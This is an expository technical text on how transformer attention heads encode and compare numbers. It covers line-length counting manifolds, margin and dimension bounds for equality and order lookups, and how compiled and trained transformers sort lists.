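When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear function of the vectors after the first layer also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Such good linear prediction is weak evidence for a magnitude code, since a curve can rise steadily in one direction while bending in several others.

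The curve is a place code, meaning that different features respond to different ranges of character counts. The researchers found ten such features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracted from the model's activity. One responded between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. The ranges were wider for larger counts, so the code distinguishes neighbouring counts less sharply towards the end of a long line.

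As two counts grew further apart, their overlap fell, became negative, and then rose again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and show that it comes from squeezing a narrow bump of overlap into a few dimensions. Keeping only the bump's strongest frequencies produces the same pattern. A code built from frequencies explained at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible code with the same number of dimensions, even though it ignored the widening ranges. In later layers, the bumps became narrower and the ringing stronger.

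To test whether the model uses this code, they replaced the part of the vectors in the six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break.

Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the character count with the line width. The current token's query carries the character count, and the key of an earlier newline token carries the width of the line that ended there. The head matches these values at a fixed offset, because its matrices rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is almost full, and the same matrices work for any line width.

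Gurnee and colleagues note that a magnitude code couldn't do this, because the product of the count and the width has no natural threshold. It would also need very long vectors or very small steps to represent 150 values.

The code's tolerance matters because the model's count is imprecise. Classifiers trained to read the count after the first layer had a root mean squared error of about five characters. A circular code with 150 values and three frequencies, which also has six dimensions, gives a rough comparison. In that code, a count that is wrong by five still gets 90% of the full score.

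Singling out one exact count from its neighbours with that circular code would take a scale of about 1,300. The boundary head has an easier task because earlier lines in a fixed-width document have similar lengths, so it rarely has to distinguish a newline for width 80 from one for width 81. It mainly has to give the newlines more or less attention depending on how much space is left.

A single boundary head's output is ambiguous: one head produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer, each most sensitive over a different range. Their summed output follows a curve on which the remaining distances are evenly spaced, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

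The last step is to decide whether the next word fits, which means comparing its length with the number of characters remaining. The model does this without searching the context. Late in the network, the two numbers lie in nearly orthogonal parts of the same vector, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

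It is less clear how general this geometry is. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found features with hill-shaped responses to position in a line, but reported that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a result that contradicts Anthropic's.

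## What equality and order cost over all possible codes

Finding larger values is easier than finding equal values when there are very few dimensions, but harder when there are many. Showing this requires results about every possible code, because if one code does badly, another might do better.

To compare the two requests, treat each as a yes-or-no question about every pair of values. Equality asks whether key value b equals query value a, and order asks whether b is larger than a. Each question gives an n-by-n table with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a code answers the question if every score q_a · k_b has the same sign as the table's entry. This version of order corresponds to larger-than-query lookup. (Largest-value lookup needs no such table, since one dimension is always enough for it.)

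### Splitting the tables into simple parts

Singular value decomposition splits a table into rank-one parts, and the singular values are the sizes of those parts. Each dimension of a head can supply one part, so if the singular values fall quickly, a few dimensions can reproduce most of the table.

The order table has the singular values

σ_j = 1 / sin((2j − 1)π / 2n), for j = 1, …, n

They come in equal pairs. For 1,000 values, the largest pairs are about 637, 212 and 127, in the proportions 1, 1/3 and 1/5. For equality, the natural comparison is the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1. No part of it matters more than any other, so d dimensions capture only d/n of its squared entries:

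| Dimensions, for 1,000 values | Share of the order table | Share of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 6.4% |

The ±1 version of the equality table has one large singular value, n − 2. The corresponding component is a constant table that classifies every pair as unequal. It accounts for nearly all of the sum of squared entries, but adding it to the scores wouldn't change the softmax output.

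A similar caution applies to the 81%. The best two-dimensional approximation to the order table is a sine wave in the difference b − a. It is accurate for values far from the threshold, but for a key just above the query it gives only 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,000 values, when the correct entry is 1. Few pairs lie so close to the threshold, so these errors add little to the total squared error, and a head that has to be right about every pair should be judged by a stricter measure.

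### Margin and sign-rank

The margin of a code is the smallest absolute score when its vectors have length at most one. With a margin of 0.1, every yes scores at least 0.1 and every no scores at most −0.1. The sign-rank of a table is the smallest number of dimensions in which some code gives every score the correct sign, however small the margin.

Both quantities come largely from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when one holds a and the other holds b. *Structure in Communication Complexity and Constant-Cost Complexity Classes* (2024) gives a sign-rank of 3 for the equality table and 2 for the order table. A low sign-rank doesn't guarantee a good margin, because the order table's margin shrinks as the table grows (*Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant*, 2025).

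### The best margins with unlimited dimensions

A theorem from 2003 gives the best possible margin for each table. The same formula covers both:

best margin = n / (sum of the singular values of the ±1 table)

For equality, one singular value is n − 2 and the other n − 1 are all 2. They add up to 3n − 4, so the best margin is n/(3n − 4), which falls towards 1/3 as n grows. For order, the sum of the singular values grows like (2n/π) ln n, so the best margin falls like π/(2 ln n).

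The proof has two halves. The first builds a code that reaches the margin:

1. Split the table into its rank-one parts. Each part is a singular value σ times a column of numbers for the queries and a row of numbers for the keys.
2. Multiply both sets of numbers by √σ and use them as one coordinate of the query and key vectors. Each dot product then reproduces the table's entry exactly, +1 or −1.
3. In these two tables, all the resulting vectors have the same squared length, the sum of the singular values divided by n. Shrinking them to length one divides every score by that number.

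The second half shows that no code can do better. Give every pair a weight W(a, b) that is positive where the answer is yes and negative where it is no, and let the absolute weights add up to one. If a code has margin m, every term W(a, b) q_a · k_b is at least m|W(a, b)|, so the terms add up to at least m. But the sum can't exceed n times the largest singular value of W, because there are n queries and n keys of length at most one. This gives

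m ≤ n × (largest singular value of W)

The bound is strongest when W has no large singular value. We can construct such a W by replacing all the singular values in the table's singular value decomposition with the same number, then scaling the result so that the absolute values of its entries add up to one. For equality and order, the new entries happen to keep the right signs, and the bound equals the margin from the first half.

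Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, use this weighting argument to derive the limit of n/(3n − 4) for equality. They define the margin with vectors of length one and a threshold of zero, so their results apply to the margin used here. (Allowing shorter vectors changes nothing, because lengthening a vector to one can only increase its absolute scores.)

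The 1/3 for equality comes from adjusting one-hot vectors. They give equal values a score of 1 and different values a score of 0, but a yes-or-no answer needs the score for different values to be negative. We can multiply the one-hot vectors by √(2/3) and add a coordinate that is −√(1/3) in every query and +√(1/3) in every key. Equal values then score 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and different values score −1/3, however many values there are. Replacing the one-hot vectors with n unit vectors that point as far away from each other as possible, with pairwise dot products of −1/(n − 1), gives the small remaining improvement.

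The best margin for order shrinks as the number of values, n, grows. In the optimal weighting, a pair's weight is roughly proportional to one over its distance from the threshold. Distances from 1 to 10 therefore contribute about as much in total as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n adds about the same amount to the denominator of the best margin. *The discrepancy of greater-than* (Srinivasan and Yehudayoff, 2023) uses nearly the same weights to find the discrepancy of the order table, a related measure of how well simple patterns can match it, and also gets π/(2 ln n) to leading order. Earlier researchers had used weights based on the first binary digit in which two numbers differ, which give only the weaker limit of about 1/√(ln n).

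### Exact values for 64 and 1,000 values

The formula π/(2 ln n) is too optimistic for practical sizes. It gives 0.38 for 64 values and 0.23 for 1,000. The exact formula is

best margin for order = n / [1/sin(π/2n) + 1/sin(3π/2n) + … + 1/sin((2n − 1)π/2n)]

which gives 0.277 and 0.187. A close approximation is π/(2(ln n + 1.51)), and the extra 1.51 explains why the leading term overshoots.

| Number of values | Best margin for equality | Best margin for order |
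|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.503 |
| 16 | 0.364 | 0.367 |
| 17 | 0.3617 | 0.3615 |
| 64 | 0.340 | 0.277 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.187 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 0.102 |

With 4 to 16 values, the best margin for order is larger than the best margin for equality. From 17 values on, equality has the larger margin, but its advantage grows slowly, from a factor of 1.8 for a thousand values to 3.3 for a million. These differences are much smaller than those between particular codes. The magnitude and thermometer codes made order look much harder than it has to be.

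### Order in two dimensions

Order needs only two dimensions, and the sine wave from the decomposition shows how. Put the key for b at the angle πb/n, so that the keys cover half a circle. Put the query for a at the angle π(a + ½)/n plus a quarter turn. All the vectors have length one, and the score is

S(a, b) = sin(π(b − a − ½)/n)

With five values, the scores for query 3 against keys 1 to 5 are −1, −0.81, −0.31, 0.31 and 0.81. In general, the score is positive for every key larger than the query and negative for the rest, and its smallest absolute value is sin(π/(2n)), or about 1.57/n.

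No two-dimensional code has a larger margin. For each query, draw the line through the origin at right angles to the query vector. The n lines divide the plane into n gaps, counting opposite gaps as one. Each gap must contain a key or the opposite of a key. Otherwise the two queries whose lines border the gap would have dot products of the same sign with every key, or of opposite signs with every key, and no two rows of the order table are identical or exact opposites. For a margin m, that vector must be at an angle of at least arcsin m from both edges of its gap. Each gap is therefore at least 2 arcsin m wide, and the n gaps together make a half-turn, so m is at most sin(π/2n).

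### Equality in three dimensions

Two dimensions are too few for equality with four or more values. Bangachev and colleagues state this as a special case of an older result about queries that each have k relevant items among n. If every set of k items must be retrievable and n is at least 3k + 1, the sign-rank is exactly 2k + 1. Equality is the case k = 1, so its sign-rank is 3 when there are at least four values.

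With three dimensions, the circle code from the discussion of ordered codes works once it has a threshold. Shrink the circle vectors and add a coordinate with opposite signs in queries and keys, as in the one-hot construction. More generally, if different values overlap by at most c in some code with vectors of length one, the best choice of the extra coordinate gives a margin of

(1 − c) / (3 + c)

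On the circle, c = cos(2π/n), and the margin is about 4.9/n². Bangachev and colleagues analyse a different construction, in which the key holds 1, t and t² for a number t, and the query holds the coefficients of a polynomial that is positive only at the right key. They guarantee a margin of about 0.2/n², which is smaller but shrinks at the same rate.

That rate is the best possible in three dimensions. With five or more values, a plane through the origin must be able to separate each key from all the others, so the keys form the corners of a convex polygon on a sphere. The polygon's edge lengths add up to at most one full circle, and so do the turns at its corners. With n corners, some corner must therefore have edges and a turn of order 1/n, so it sticks out by only about 1/n².

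| Code | 64 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Order, two dimensions | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| Equality, two dimensions | impossible | impossible |
| Equality, circle with a threshold, three dimensions | 0.0012 | 0.000005 |
| Order, unlimited dimensions | 0.277 | 0.187 |
| Equality, unlimited dimensions | 0.340 | 0.334 |

In three dimensions, a head can still use the half-circle code for order, and its margin for 1,000 values is about 300 times as large as that of the circle code for equality. With unlimited dimensions, equality's margin is nearly twice as large as order's. The singular values suggest why the ranking reverses. Order has two parts much larger than the rest, which are enough to get the signs right, and a long tail of smaller parts. A code needs that tail to separate close values well, but including it uses up some of the vectors' limited length.

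### Where the ranking changes

Extra dimensions quickly improve both codes. For order, a second circle of higher frequency makes the scores change faster near the threshold. With 1,000 values, adding a circle with 51 times the frequency of the original half-circle and about a thirteenth of its strength raises the margin from 0.0016 to about 0.007, using four dimensions in total. For equality, four dimensions allow the values to spread over an ordinary sphere instead of a circle, with the fourth dimension holding the threshold. The margin is then about 0.002, which is hundreds of times larger than in three dimensions but still smaller than the margin of the four-dimensional order code.

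With enough dimensions, equality can have a larger margin than order can. The best margin for order with 1,000 values is 0.187, whatever the dimension. By the formula above, an equality code beats this if its worst overlap is below 0.37. By the earlier estimate for the worst pair, random signs achieve that in roughly 190 dimensions.

Well-designed codes need fewer dimensions. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) studies equality in models that match images with captions, where each image must score high with its own caption and low with all others. It shows that at a fixed margin, the number of pairs can grow exponentially with the dimension. For a margin of 0.1 and a threshold of zero, its bounds imply that each added dimension multiplies the largest possible number of pairs by between about 1.30 and 1.66. If these long-run rates held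 exactly at small sizes, 1,000 values would need between 14 and 27 dimensions. At a margin of 0.187, the guaranteed rate corresponds to about 93 dimensions for 1,000 values.

So for 1,000 values, the ranking changes somewhere between three dimensions and roughly 100 to 200. The theorems don't determine exactly where, because they don't give order's best margin at intermediate dimensions. A typical head with 64 or 128 dimensions may be on either side of the change.

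### How many dimensions come close to the best margin

The codes that reach the best margins use about n dimensions. The main theorem of Bangachev and colleagues (2026) shows that for large tables, far fewer are enough. If m is the best margin with unlimited dimensions, a code with margin (1 − ε)m exists in

C × ln n / m²

dimensions, where C depends only on ε and grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴.

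The proof applies a random projection only to the keys of the best code and allows the queries to change, so it doesn't have to preserve the sign of every original query-key score. For each row of the table, it reverses every key whose answer should be no. A query with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. The projection therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these averages, and by a classical lemma, averages of a limited number of keys approximate all the others. This shows that suitable queries exist but doesn't construct them.

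For equality, m stays near 1/3, so the bound on the required dimension grows in proportion to ln n. For order, 1/m² grows like (ln n)², so the bound grows like (ln n)³. With the same C, the bound for order is about 3 times that for equality at 1,000 values and 11 times at a million. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that order needs more dimensions.

The constants also make the theorem unhelpful for small tables. With 1,000 values, the proof's constants give a figure of more than 100,000 dimensions for half the best equality margin, but 1,000 dimensions are enough to reach the full margin. The theorem describes how the required number of dimensions grows, but it can't be used to choose the size of an attention head.

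### Softmax sets a separate threshold for each query

The margin compares each score with zero, but softmax compares only the scores of different keys for the same query. Bangachev and colleagues (2025) prove that two common training losses differ in the same way. A sigmoid loss treats every pair separately and reaches zero only if one threshold separates all matching pairs from all the others. A softmax-type loss requires only a threshold for each query, which can differ between queries.

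With separate thresholds, each request needs one fewer dimension. Equality then needs only the two dimensions of the circle, and order needs only the one dimension of a magnitude code. When the keys in that code run from −1 to 1, the gap between neighbours is at most 2/(n − 1).

They also increase the best separation. For equality, the best gap between the right key and any wrong one rises from 2n/(3n − 4), twice the margin, to n/(n − 1). For 1,000 values, that is from 0.67 to 1.00. For order, the gap can at most double, because any code with a threshold for each query can store that threshold in one extra dimension and keep at least half its margin. The best gap for 1,000 values is therefore between 0.37 and 0.75, which is less than for equality.

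The margin applies directly when the head has a sink key that scores zero, such as an all-zeros key, because the sink then acts as the threshold. The head needs a scale of about 34 for the best equality code and 62 for the best order code to give the sink 99% of the weight when all 1,000 values are present and none of them fits.

Larger-than-query lookup has to divide attention among all the larger items, so correct signs are still not enough. The best order code divides attention equally among them because all its positive scores are equal. Without a sink, a scale of about 31 keeps at least 99% of the weight on the larger items whenever there are any, compared with about 364 for the thermometer code under the same limit on vector length. The best order code uses all n dimensions, consistent with the earlier result that equal scores for all larger items require at least n − 2 dimensions.

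The half-circle code, in contrast, gives the larger items very unequal scores. For the query 1 among 1,000 values, the score peaks near the value 501. If the scores were scaled up enough to separate the values next to the threshold, the items near 501 would take almost all the attention. A sigmoid unit can use the code's two dimensions to determine whether one number is larger than another, but softmax doesn't spread its attention over all the larger numbers.

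### Training may miss the best codes

Gradient descent may not find the codes that the theorems prove exist. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested this for document search. They gave every document and every query its own freely adjustable vector, so no language model limited the result. Each possible pair of documents was the correct answer to one query. They trained the vectors directly on these answers with a softmax-type loss and added documents until training no longer reached perfect accuracy.

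With 100 documents, training needed more than 18 dimensions. The lower bound Weller and colleagues had proved for a margin of 0.1 was only 4.

Bangachev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss. Training produced codes with a positive margin in close to 5 dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents. With the softmax-type loss, their results agreed with those of Weller and colleagues. The large dimensions in the original experiment therefore came mostly from the loss, not from a shortage of suitable codes.

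The difference probably arises because a softmax-type loss penalises a query whose two relevant documents score differently, even if both score far above all the others. This penalty grows without limit as the scale increases. A sigmoid loss only requires both to score above the threshold. A similar constraint applies to attention that has to cover several items equally, but neither experiment trained attention heads.

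Full-sized models also have margins far below the theoretical limits. Bangachev and colleagues (2025) measured the margins of eight SigLIP models, which Google trained with a sigmoid loss to match images and text. Even without the worst 5% of matching pairs and the worst 5% of non-matching pairs, the margins were between 0.010 and 0.014, in 768 to 1,152 dimensions. Real images and captions are much messier than a fixed list of values, so these figures don't predict the margin of a head that compares numbers.

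### Bounds for arbitrary relations don't apply to order

Several lower bounds count how many different relations a code must be able to express. Adler's bound on storing arbitrary pairs works this way, as does the theorem of Weller and colleagues. If every set of k items among n must have a query that puts it above all other items, with a score gap of at least 2γ, they prove that

d ≥ ln(number of such sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

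Queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions, so d must be large enough to fit one query per set. For all sets of 500 among 1,000 values and γ = 0.1, this requires at least 288 dimensions.

A query for the values above 500 also selects 500 items, but the figure of 288 dimensions does not apply to order, because order needs only one set of each size, each contained in the next larger one, and not every possible set of 500 values. Applying the same spacing argument to the 1,000 queries that order needs gives a bound of only 3 dimensions. That is probably far too low for a margin of 0.1, because the argument uses only the number of queries and does not account for how close the values on either side of a threshold are.

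The best margins differ in a similar way. For arbitrary sets of k items among a much larger number of values, Bangachev and colleagues (2026) show that the best margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for sets of 100. Order has a larger best margin, 0.187, even though its queries select up to 999 of 1,000 values. The number of pairs in a relation is therefore a poor predictor of its best margin.

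## Sorting, which needs both equality and order

Sorting requires finding both larger values and equal values. To put 8, 3 and 5 in order, a network has to compare the numbers by size and match each one with its position in the sorted list. A hand-written program can do this in two separate lookups. Trained transformers tend to sort in other ways, and some hardly use the attention scores.

### A sorting program with two lookups

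*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation compares values at every pair of positions and marks the pairs that pass a test, such as "equal" or "smaller". The marked pairs correspond to an attention pattern. The "aggregate" operation averages values over the marked positions, as an attention head does with value vectors. Calculations within a single position correspond to feed-forward layers.

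If all the numbers are different, the sorting program has two steps:

1. Each item selects all the smaller items and counts them. The count is the item's rank, which is also the position it should move to (counting from 0).
2. Each position selects the item whose rank equals the position's own index, and copies it.

For the list 8, 3, 5, the steps give:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
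| Item | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Smaller items | 3 and 5 | none | 3 |
| Rank of the item | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Item that moves here | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The first step is larger-than-query lookup with the values numbered backwards, so it needs the same resources. The second step is a same-value lookup in which the queries come from the positions and the keys from the ranks. Every position has exactly one match, so this lookup needs no sink key.

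### Counting with an average

A head outputs an average, which makes counting awkward. If every item holds the number 1, the average is 1 whether the head attends to two items or twenty. Weiss and colleagues solve this with a start token. The head attends equally to the start token and every selected item, so with c selected items the start token gets a weight of 1/(c + 1). A feed-forward layer then takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1 to get c. In the example, the 8 gives the start token a weight of 1/3, the 3 gives it 1 and the 5 gives it 1/2, so the counts are 2, 0 and 1. Without a start token, the program has to use the first item of the list instead, and it needs a second head to check whether that item was selected.

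This method works only if the selected items all have nearly the same score as the start token. Suppose the head instead used a magnitude code with a threshold, so that item b scored a − b − ½ for query a and the start token scored 0. For the query 8, the start token would get a weight of about 1/104, and the formula would give a count of 103 smaller items instead of two.

Even small score differences matter in a long list. If an item has 99 smaller items and all their scores are 0.005 too high, the count is off by one half, and rounding may give the wrong rank. The items that don't belong in the count are easier to deal with. In a list of L items, a gap slightly above ln(2L), which is only 5.3 for 100 items, keeps their total contribution below one half. Giving every selected item exactly the same score is harder. As with the thermometer keys, it takes almost as many dimensions as there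 are values.

Repeated numbers need an extra rule. Without it, both fives in the list 5, 3, 5 would have rank 1, so position 1 would have two matches and position 2 would have none. The general version of the program ranks each item by counting the smaller items plus any equal items earlier in the list, which gives ranks of 1, 0 and 2. The first step then contains an equality test on the numbers and an order test on their positions, as well as the original order test.

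### How Tracr encodes the values

A RASP program doesn't specify which vectors represent its values. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that chooses these vectors and turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It encodes a numerical variable as a magnitude in one dimension, and a categorical variable as a one-hot vector over all the values it can take. The compiler can list all the possible values because the vocabulary and the length of the list are finite.

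Tracr's attention layers accept only categorical inputs. One-hot vectors make the compiler's job easy because they pick single entries out of a matrix. If e_a and e_b are the one-hot vectors of two values and W is the query-key matrix, then

e_aᵀ W e_b = W(a, b)

So the compiler can copy the desired score matrix into the weights. For "equal", W has high entries on the diagonal and low entries elsewhere. For "smaller", it has high entries on one side of the diagonal. An arbitrary test, such as "one of these 40 pairs", would be just as easy to write down.

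W stores all the information about order, like the stored table of pairs discussed under near-orthogonal codes, except that here nothing is compressed and the entries don't interfere with each other. This requires more width, because each variable in the program gets its own set of dimensions, orthogonal to those of all other variables, and a categorical variable needs one dimension for every value.

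Repeated numbers make this worse. Tracr doesn't support the "smaller, or equal and earlier" test, so Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of the position to each number before sorting, which makes all the numbers different. But every combination of number and position is then a separate value, so lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50 could need 510 dimensions for this variable instead of 51.

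They also tested whether the sorting program still works in a narrower network. They took the compiled sorter for distinct numbers, froze its weights, and trained a single matrix to compress its vectors into fewer dimensions. The training objective was to match the original network's final output and the output of each layer. The compressed network's accuracy was nearly perfect, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals.

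Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the rank. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot vector, whereas the compressed network seems to store it as a number in one dimension. The second step is a same-value lookup, which a magnitude code can't perform alone, so probably either the compressed keys contain another component or the rest of the network compensates for an imprecise lookup.

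### Producing the sorted list one number at a time

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a transformer that doesn't use ranks. The network receives an unsorted list, a separator and then the sorted list, for example 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8. From the separator onwards, it has to predict the next number. The design comes from McDougall, who worked out its basic mechanism in 2023.

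The main version has one attention layer with two heads and no feed-forward layers. Each list contains ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Because no number repeats, the model can predict the next one by finding the smallest number larger than the current one. The sorted numbers already in the context don't interfere, because none of them is larger than the current one. The only exception is at the separator, where the model has to find the smallest number in the list.

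The trained score matrices have the shape this lookup needs. In each number's row, the score is low at the number itself, highest for keys just above the number, and then falls as the keys get larger. The OV circuit copies the attended number.

An idealised version of this table shows that it combines two requests:

S(a, b) = −s · b − T · [b ≤ a]

Here [b ≤ a] is 1 if b is at most a, and 0 otherwise. The first term is a magnitude code with a negative slope, which gives smaller keys higher scores. The second is a penalty that excludes the current number and everything below it, so the smallest number above the current one scores highest.

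The penalty T must outweigh the effect of the slope s. If the only number above the current one is 50 and the context also contains 0, T has to exceed 50s, or 0 will score at least as high as 50. With a slope of 1, the penalty must therefore be more than 50, even though the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.

Trained networks seem to use a simpler method for this. Qi and Zhong found next-larger lookup in a smaller, single-head sorter that they built during a training course in January 2023. It sorted ten different numbers from 0 to 14, and it passed a test that covered every possible set of numbers but not every order. For a current number q, the head's attention roughly followed the expected pattern, except that it gave q itself more attention than the numbers from q + 6 upwards.

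This is harmless for numbers seven or more above q, because with ten of the fifteen numbers in the list, the next number is at most six away. A distance of six occurs in only nine of the 3,003 possible sets, and the network's largest loss was on one of them, where 6 follows 0. So the network had learned a penalty that was large enough for most lists but did not cleanly separate larger numbers from smaller ones.

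### How few dimensions the next-larger lookup needs

Next-larger lookup doesn't need equal scores, so it can use a much smaller code than larger-than-query lookup, even though the penalty term seems to need as many dimensions. Two dimensions are enough if the values get closer and closer together.

Suppose each value b sits at the point t_b = 1 − 3^(−b) on a line, and the query for a targets the point t_{a+1}. With the squared-term code from the discussion of neighbours, the score is the negative squared distance from that point, apart from a term that softmax ignores. Each gap between consecutive values is a third of the one before, so the distance from a + 1 down to a is more than twice the distance from a + 1 up to any larger value. The ranking is therefore a + 1, a + 2 and so on up to the largest value, followed by a and the values below it.

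For the values 1 to 5 and the query 2, the calculation gives:

| Key value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the line | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Score (negative squared distance) | −0.0878 | −0.0055 | 0 | −0.0006 | −0.0011 |

One dimension would not be enough, since a head can only favour the ends of a line. A second dimension removes this limit but gives very little separation. The gap shrinks by a factor of nine with each additional value, and for 51 numbers the smallest gap is about 10⁻⁴⁸.

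The trained sorters didn't need such a code. In the main network of Urdshals and Urdshals, the item vectors have 96 entries for 51 numbers, so every number can have its own direction, and each head has 48 dimensions. Qi and Zhong's network has vectors of 56 entries for fifteen numbers. These experiments show that gradient descent can find a next-larger lookup when there are plenty of dimensions for the numbers, but not how well a head would perform that lookup with a thousand numbers in 64 dimensions.

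### Two heads divide the number range

Early in training, the two heads in the larger sorter copy overlapping sets of numbers. Later they split the range into continuous stretches, and each head's OV circuit copies only the numbers in its own stretches. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting and ask what determines how long the stretches are.

Their answer involves the distance between neighbours in the sorted list. When ten numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 50, neighbours are 4.7 apart on average. This average falls to 2.5 with 20 numbers, and rises to 18.3 with ten numbers from 0 to 200. They trained networks on many such datasets and measured how quickly the scores fell from left to right in the parts of the score matrix that each head uses. They averaged these slopes, weighting each part by how often the training lists used it, and divided the result by the typical size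 of the scores.

Among the networks that split the range, the slope times the average distance stayed almost constant. The straight line that they fitted to the products gives these values:

| Average distance between neighbours | Slope | Slope times distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 18.3 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Between the first row and the last, the distance grows about sevenfold, while the product rises by only 13%. The stretches also get longer, roughly in proportion to the distance.

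Urdshals and Urdshals explain this with the sequence 10, 12, 15. When the current number is 10, the head has to attend more to 12 than to 15. If the OV circuit copies both equally well, the result depends only on their scores. The difference between those scores is the slope times 3, the distance between 12 and 15. Lists with closer numbers therefore need a steeper slope for the same difference in scores.

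A head can make its slope steeper by covering a shorter stretch. If its scores can fall by at most R across a stretch w numbers long, the slope can be at most R/w, so halving the length allows twice the slope. According to this account, training shortens the stretches until the head distinguishes typical neighbours well enough that a steeper slope would hardly reduce the loss. If the length of a stretch is proportional to the distance between neighbours, each stretch contains about the same number of list items in every dataset.

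### How far the explanation goes

Urdshals and Urdshals list several approximations in this argument. The argument replaces the varying distances in real lists with their average, treats the scores in each row as a straight line, and assumes that training uses all the rows in a region equally often. The example also assumes that the OV circuit copies all the numbers in a stretch with the same strength. Given these approximations, the product is surprisingly constant.

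One of these assumptions clearly fails at large distances. The main network's score matrices were divided into nine regions. Four lie away from the diagonal, so they matter only when the next number is far from the current one, and together they handle less than 1% of the cases in training. Three of these four were used by the training lists, and their average losses were between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the regions next to the diagonal. In two of the four, the scores even rose from left to right. As in Qi and Zhong's sorter, the lookup works well only at distances that were common in training.

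Other results support a link between the slope and the training lists. While the main network was learning to split the range, its loss fell on lists like its training data, but not on lists with an average distance of 2.2. A network trained on lists with these closer values did much worse on the original ones.

The constant product is weaker evidence about the score gap, however, because the slope is relative to the typical size of the scores, while softmax depends on absolute differences. Two networks with the same product could have different score gaps if one has larger scores overall. The argument also covers only neighbours within the same stretch. If 12 belongs to one head and 15 to the other, the choice depends partly on how strongly each head writes its answer, which a steeper slope within each stretch doesn't determine.

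Urdshals and Urdshals didn't change the slopes in a trained network to see whether it would then sort closer or wider lists best, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They also didn't check how the results depend on the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which might set the limit R. They trained the main network with three random seeds, and the number of stretches varied by at most one.

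The network trained without weight decay still divided the range, but more weakly and noisily. It also reached the lowest loss of all. So the limit on the scores can't come from weight decay alone, and a clean division isn't necessary for sorting well.

The researchers also connect the division with simplicity. They estimated each network's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more nearby weight settings work equally well. The coefficient fell when the heads divided the range. This fits the slope explanation but doesn't test it, because a network could become simpler for other reasons.

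### When one head does the lookup

The average distance doesn't determine how the heads divide the work, because its variance matters too. In one series of datasets, the average distance stayed near 5 and Urdshals and Urdshals varied the spread:

| Variance of the distance | What the two heads do |
|---|---|
| 3.9 to 6.8 | One head sorts, and the other is almost switched off |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head sorts, and the other suppresses copying |
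| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the range |

In the middle case, the second head attends to the same numbers as the first but lowers their output scores instead of raising them. In one such network, trained on lists with an average distance of 2.2, the second head first covered shorter and shorter stretches, then covered none and switched to suppression. Removing it at the end of training left the accuracy unchanged and increased the loss slightly, so the first head was doing the entire next-larger lookup.

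So one head can handle all 51 numbers, and the second helps mainly when the distances vary a lot. With regular distances, a single slope suits nearly every pair of neighbours. When some neighbours are 1 apart and others 15 apart, a head needs a steep slope for the close ones and a large penalty for the distant ones, and the formula above shows that these two requirements grow together. This may be why the work tends to be split between two heads when lists are irregular, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

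### Sorting with almost equal attention

When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort, the networks didn't reproduce the two-step program. The lists contained up to 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100, and the networks had to output the whole sorted list at once. The program needs two layers with one head each. Networks of that size averaged 99.8% accuracy, but networks with only one layer still reached 99.0%, and one layer with two heads and wider vectors reached 99.9%. In the other tasks, removing a layer usually reduced accuracy much more.

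The single-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the list. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a form of bucket sort, which counts how often each symbol occurs. These counts determine the whole sorted list. If a list contains two As, one B and three Cs, its first two sorted positions hold A, the third holds B and the rest hold C. Attention only gathers the counts, and the network then uses them to compute the symbol at each position. The alphabet has to be limited because the network needs a separate count for each symbol.

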